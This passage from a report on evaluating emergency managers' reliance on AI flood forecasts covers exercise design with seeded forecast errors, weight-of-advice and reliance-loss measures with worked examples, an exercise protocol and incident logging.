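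Recruiting more managers would show more precisely how people respond to those three forecasts, but not how they would respond to a fourth. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging. Most researchers would doubt a comparison between two groups of five very different people, but many accept experiments that use equally few pictures or sounds.

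The table gives a rough calculation of how much the choice of injects can matter. The calculation assumes that holding scores vary across wrong forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that two thirds of managers begin with the right answer.

| Design | Typical error in the holding score |
|---|---|
| 20 managers, all seeing the same 3 wrong forecasts | 0.18 |
| 200 managers, all seeing the same 3 wrong forecasts | 0.17 |
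| 20 managers, all seeing the same 12 wrong forecasts | 0.09 |
| 20 managers, each seeing 3 wrong forecasts out of a set of 12 | 0.10 |

Ten times as many managers would hardly improve the estimate. Showing everyone 12 wrong forecasts would halve the error in the estimate, but keeping the aid right 70% of the time would then take 40 injects, which is too many for a morning. The last design is the most practical. Four groups of five managers each see a different set of three wrong forecasts, so only the person who writes the injects has extra work. The order should also vary between groups. Otherwise nobody can tell whether managers missed the last wrong forecast because it was hard to spot or because they were tired.

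If an exercise made the aid wrong more often than usual, a county's staff would probably be more careful than they are with an aid that rarely fails. Schemmer and colleagues used this design in the hotel experiment. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but they chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

### Partway to the forecast

Many forecasts are numbers, and a manager can move partway towards a number. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

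weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a manager expects a crest of 18 feet, sees a forecast of 24 and settles on 21, the estimate has moved 3 of the 6 feet toward the forecast, so the weight given to the forecast is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the manager ignored the forecast and 1 if the manager adopted it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A supplier's description of a flood model may also affect how far managers move towards its forecasts, whether or not the description is accurate.

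People who give advice the same average weight may use it very differently. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out that someone who ignores the advice seven times and adopts it fully three times has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. They asked 89 people to estimate the mix of two colours in a display, then gave them a machine's estimate. Some people trusted the machine more when its estimate was far from their own, and others trusted it less, but a simple average of the two estimates best described what participants did.

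Averaging works well for colours because the two estimates have separate errors that partly cancel out. It can be dangerous beside a levee that holds 22 feet of water. The manager who moved from 18 feet to 21 gave the forecast half the weight but still has no plan for water over the levee. An exercise should record the action as well as the estimate.

The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the manager was right to revise the estimate, since a manager can move halfway towards a bad forecast. The formula becomes unstable when the first estimate and the forecast are close. A manager who expects 20 feet, sees a forecast of 20.2 and settles on 21 after a phone call from upstream gets a weight of 5. Analysts should leave such cases out and plot the rest individually before averaging them.

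### When the forecast is a probability

The switching and holding scores require someone to know whether the advice was right, but a single day's outcome can't show whether a forecast of a 10% chance of flooding was right. Given that forecast, the town whose barrier costs $200,000 and prevents $4 million of damage should put the barrier up, because its action threshold is 5%. The river will still stay low nine times out of ten, and an analyst who scored the decisions by their outcomes would count those nine good decisions as overreliance.

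*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2015 proposal to evaluate people working with AI by the information available when they decided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the mathematics for cases where a person chooses between their own judgment and an AI's recommendation, and defines four quantities.

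- The reliance level is how often the person goes with the AI when the two disagree.
- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own judgment.
- The benchmark is the best result that anyone could expect by choosing between the two case by case, using all the information available.
- The constrained benchmark is the best result that anyone could expect while following the AI exactly as often as this person did.

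The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual expected result, and it comes from following the AI at the wrong times. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline so that researchers can compare experiments, but for a single town the losses are easier to understand in dollars.

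Suppose the aid gives a 10% chance of flooding on 100 occasions when the manager would have waited without it. Because 10% is above the threshold, following the aid means putting up the barrier. The manager can also check an upstream gauge. It is rising on 40 of those occasions, when the chance of a flood is 22%, and steady on the other 60, when the chance is 2%. The average is 10%, so the aid is well calibrated, but the gauge provides information that the aid's forecast does not. The best policy is to follow the aid when the gauge is rising and wait when it is steady.

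| How the manager uses the aid | Times followed | Of those, gauge rising | Expected cost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of the forecast and the gauge | 40 | 40 | $12.8 million | $0 | $0 |
| Always follows | 100 | 40 | $20.0 million | $7.2 million | $0 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | $40.0 million | $27.2 million | $0 |
| Follows too seldom, but on good occasions | 20 | 20 | $26.4 million | $13.6 million | $0 |
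| Follows too often, and chooses badly | 60 | 30 | $23.2 million | $2.4 million | $8.0 million |
| Follows the right number of times, but chooses badly | 40 | 24 | $25.6 million | $0 | $12.8 million |

The manager in the last row has a perfect reliance level, but the town would have done better if that manager had always followed the aid. A county that tracked only how often its staff overrode the aid would miss this problem.

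The two losses need different remedies. The manager who follows the aid too seldom may need to see its past record, while the managers who choose badly may need the gauge reading next to the forecast. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) values information by how much it could reduce the expected loss if someone used it optimally. By that measure, the gauge is worth $7.2 million over the 100 occasions to a town that already has the aid, whether or not anyone looks at it.

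These figures depend on the information the manager had when deciding, not on whether the river flooded on a particular night. Putting up the barrier while the gauge is steady counts as overreliance even if a flood comes, because waiting was the better choice given that information. Waiting while the gauge is rising counts as underreliance even if the river stays low.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that explanations didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions.

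Another of the three experiments also used fake hotel reviews, but the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. A county would make the same mistake if it designed an exercise in which blindly following the aid was nearly the best policy, because the results couldn't show whether anyone had good judgment.

Estimating the 22% and the 2% is the hardest part. The designer of an exercise can set them, but for real floods they have to come from past records, and no two floods are exactly alike. If an analyst treats every flood as its own category, the benchmark relies on hindsight because it uses the outcome of each flood. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting. They use the overfitted value as an upper limit on the benchmark and get a lower limit by grouping similar cases. With only a dozen floods on record,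 the two limits could be far apart.

Gor and colleagues explicitly used perfect foresight as a benchmark in their trivia tournaments. On some questions, the AI could answer without asking its human teammates unless they had muted it beforehand. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. The missing 21% was due to both poor judgment and bad luck, which the benchmark can't separate. Only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the ideal moment, which no team could have known in advance.

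Guo and colleagues' framework covers only a choice between two recommendations. A county has more options, such as calling in the barrier crew without starting to build. An analyst can still compare the expected cost of each action with that of the best one, but would need to do further work to split the difference into a reliance loss and a discrimination loss.

### An exercise protocol

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Published scores are therefore a poor guide to how a particular county's staff would perform, and a group of counties may learn more by testing its own staff. The following design would suit about 40 managers and take half a day.

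1. Before the exercise, ask several forecasters to look at everything the participants will see, without knowing how each case ended. Each forecaster writes down the chance of flooding, and the organisers compare it with the action threshold. If the forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, use that inject for discussion but don't score it.
2. Assign the managers at random to a group with the aid and a group without it. Give both groups the same gauge readings, phone calls and radio reports.
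3. At each inject, have everyone enter an estimate and a decision. Then show the forecast to the group with the aid, give the other group the same extra minutes, and have everyone answer again.
4. Show each manager in the aid group seven sound forecasts and three with seeded errors, drawn from a set of 12. Base the errors on known failures, such as a crest that is too low in record rain, or a forecast run that is 12 hours old.
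5. Add two injects on which the aid shows no forecast. Record what the managers decide, which other sources they consult and how soon.
6. Add a quiet period in which an upstream gauge rises while the aid raises no alarm and nobody asks a question. Record who notices, and when.
7. Save all the answers, then hold the debrief.

The forecasters in step 1 keep the scoring fair. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may be able to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can. A manager who follows a wrong forecast that every other source supports was unlucky rather than overreliant. Each seeded error therefore needs a clue in the material, such as a rain gauge reading already above the forecast total.

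The group without the aid answers twice because people sometimes correct themselves on a second look. If 10% of that group correct a wrong answer without seeing a forecast, a similar change in the other group isn't evidence that the aid helped. The comparison also shows whether an abstention does harm. If managers who see a blank screen prepare for fewer floods than managers without the aid, they have probably taken the blank screen as reassurance.

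Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour the exercise is meant to measure. In the last experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. If a county's staff don't normally write down their own estimate first, the exercise may underestimate how much they overrely on the forecast on an ordinary night. With enough people, the organisers could add a group that sees the forecast straight away and compare its final decisions with those of the others. The quiet period in step 6 avoids this problem because staff aren't asked for a first answer, since a question about the river would alert them.

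Most agencies already hold a discussion after exercises that can include the debrief. *Hot Wash*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a short session led by an experienced facilitator immediately after an exercise, where players can also fill in feedback forms. Players' answers must be recorded before this discussion, because their memories of what they saw may change once they hear what others noticed. The facilitator should go through every seeded error and show the clue that gave it away. Otherwise some managers may leave believing that the real aid makes those mistakes 30% of the time.

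Evaluators could also record the scores in existing exercise paperwork. In an exercise handbook template from Montana Disaster and Emergency Services, evaluators document performance against capability targets and critical tasks. One of those tasks could be "Compares the forecast with the upstream gauge before deciding."

### A log for real incidents

An agency needs records made during real floods, because exercises can't show what people do several hours into one. Six fields per record would be enough. The example here is for an invented county.

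| Field | Example | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast version | River model, 6 p.m. run | Whether a newer forecast was available |
| Time seen | Duty officer opened it at 7:12 p.m. | Whether anyone saw the forecast before deciding |
| Stated confidence | 10% chance of passing 15 feet by 6 a.m. | Whether the forecast was above the county's threshold of 5% |
| Other evidence | Upstream gauge steady at 7:05 p.m. | Whether anything favoured a different decision |
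| Decision | 7:20 p.m.: no barrier yet, check again at 10 p.m. | What the county did, and when |
| Reason for override | Gauge steady, and crews can still finish if they start by 11 p.m. | Whether the officer had a sound reason to set the forecast aside |

The forecast was twice the threshold, so this decision would look like underreliance if the log omitted the last three fields. Those fields suggest that it was sensible to wait for more information while there was still time to build. The log should also have an entry when the aid shows no forecast, and when a forecast passes the threshold but nobody opens it.

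The log doesn't contain the officer's judgment before seeing the forecast, so an analyst can't calculate switching and holding scores from it. The county's last written plan could sometimes substitute for that judgment. If the noon plan was to leave the barrier down and the officer ordered it raised ten minutes after opening the forecast, the aid probably contributed to the change.

Some organisations already keep parts of such a record. US fire agencies store the reasons for their strategies on large fires, and the National Hurricane Center publishes an explanation with each regular forecast. A closer example is Climate RADAR, a system that turns hazard data into recommendations for residents, volunteers and city staff. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a municipal pilot in which the system logged every recommendation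 with the time, model version and data sources. City staff had asked who would be responsible if the AI was wrong. Lim reports that logging increased their trust, which they rated at 4.4 out of 5.

That rating shows that staff liked having a log, but not that they used the recommendations well. The details Lim lists would let a reviewer reconstruct what the system recommended. To measure reliance, the city would also need to record what staff decided and what else they knew.

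### Keeping the log going

The only employee of a small office will not fill in a six-field form at 3 a.m. The software can complete the first three fields, and the officer could dictate one sentence for the rest, such as "Gauge steady, waiting until ten". The software should also timestamp each entry, so that a reviewer can give less weight to a reason added the next afternoon. An agency can further limit the work by logging only when a forecast passes the threshold or is missing. The log would still include nights when staff rightly put up a barrier and the river stayed low.

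Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose the aid forecast a crest of 12 feet and the river reached 14.5, six inches below flood stage. There was no flood to investigate, but the forecast was two and a half feet too low. People have near misses too, as when an officer is about to reopen a road and a deputy reports water across it. The software can find forecast errors by comparing every forecast with the gauge, whether or not the river passed the threshold. The officer's near miss has to be reported by the officer, who will probably do so only if earlier reports led to improvements and not to blame. Even so, small errors during ordinary high water may be a poor guide to how the aid will perform in record floods.

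One county's log will stay small for years. An officer who overrides the aid five times and is right four times may just have been lucky, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 19% of the time. Counties can pool their logs, but 50 counties that followed the same forecast for the same storm are closer to one case than to 50, just as three wrong injects are weak evidence however many managers see them. A pooled log should therefore count storms as well as decisions. Until it covers many storms, it is most useful for finding particular problems, such as forecasts that nobody opens overnight, and for supplying realistic errors for the next exercise.

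Officials may also worry that a log will be used against them. Lawyers can ask for it in a lawsuit, and journalists may be able to get it under public records laws. An official who expects this may write vague reasons, or follow the aid against better evidence because only overrides require an explanation. The form could reduce that pressure by asking for a reason whether the official follows the aid or overrides it.

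A log can also protect the officers who use the forecasts. Courts were still considering the decisions at Wivenhoe Dam ten years after the flood, and few people can remember for that long which forecast they had open at a given time. An entry showing that the gauge was steady at 7:12 p.m. and that the officer planned to check again at 10 p.m. would help the officer explain a decision that turned out badly. Before the first flood season, the agency should agree with its lawyers on who can read the log, how long to keep it and how to correct a mistake without deleting the original entry. Staff should record only what they saw, what they decided and why, and leave any discussion of fault to a separate review.
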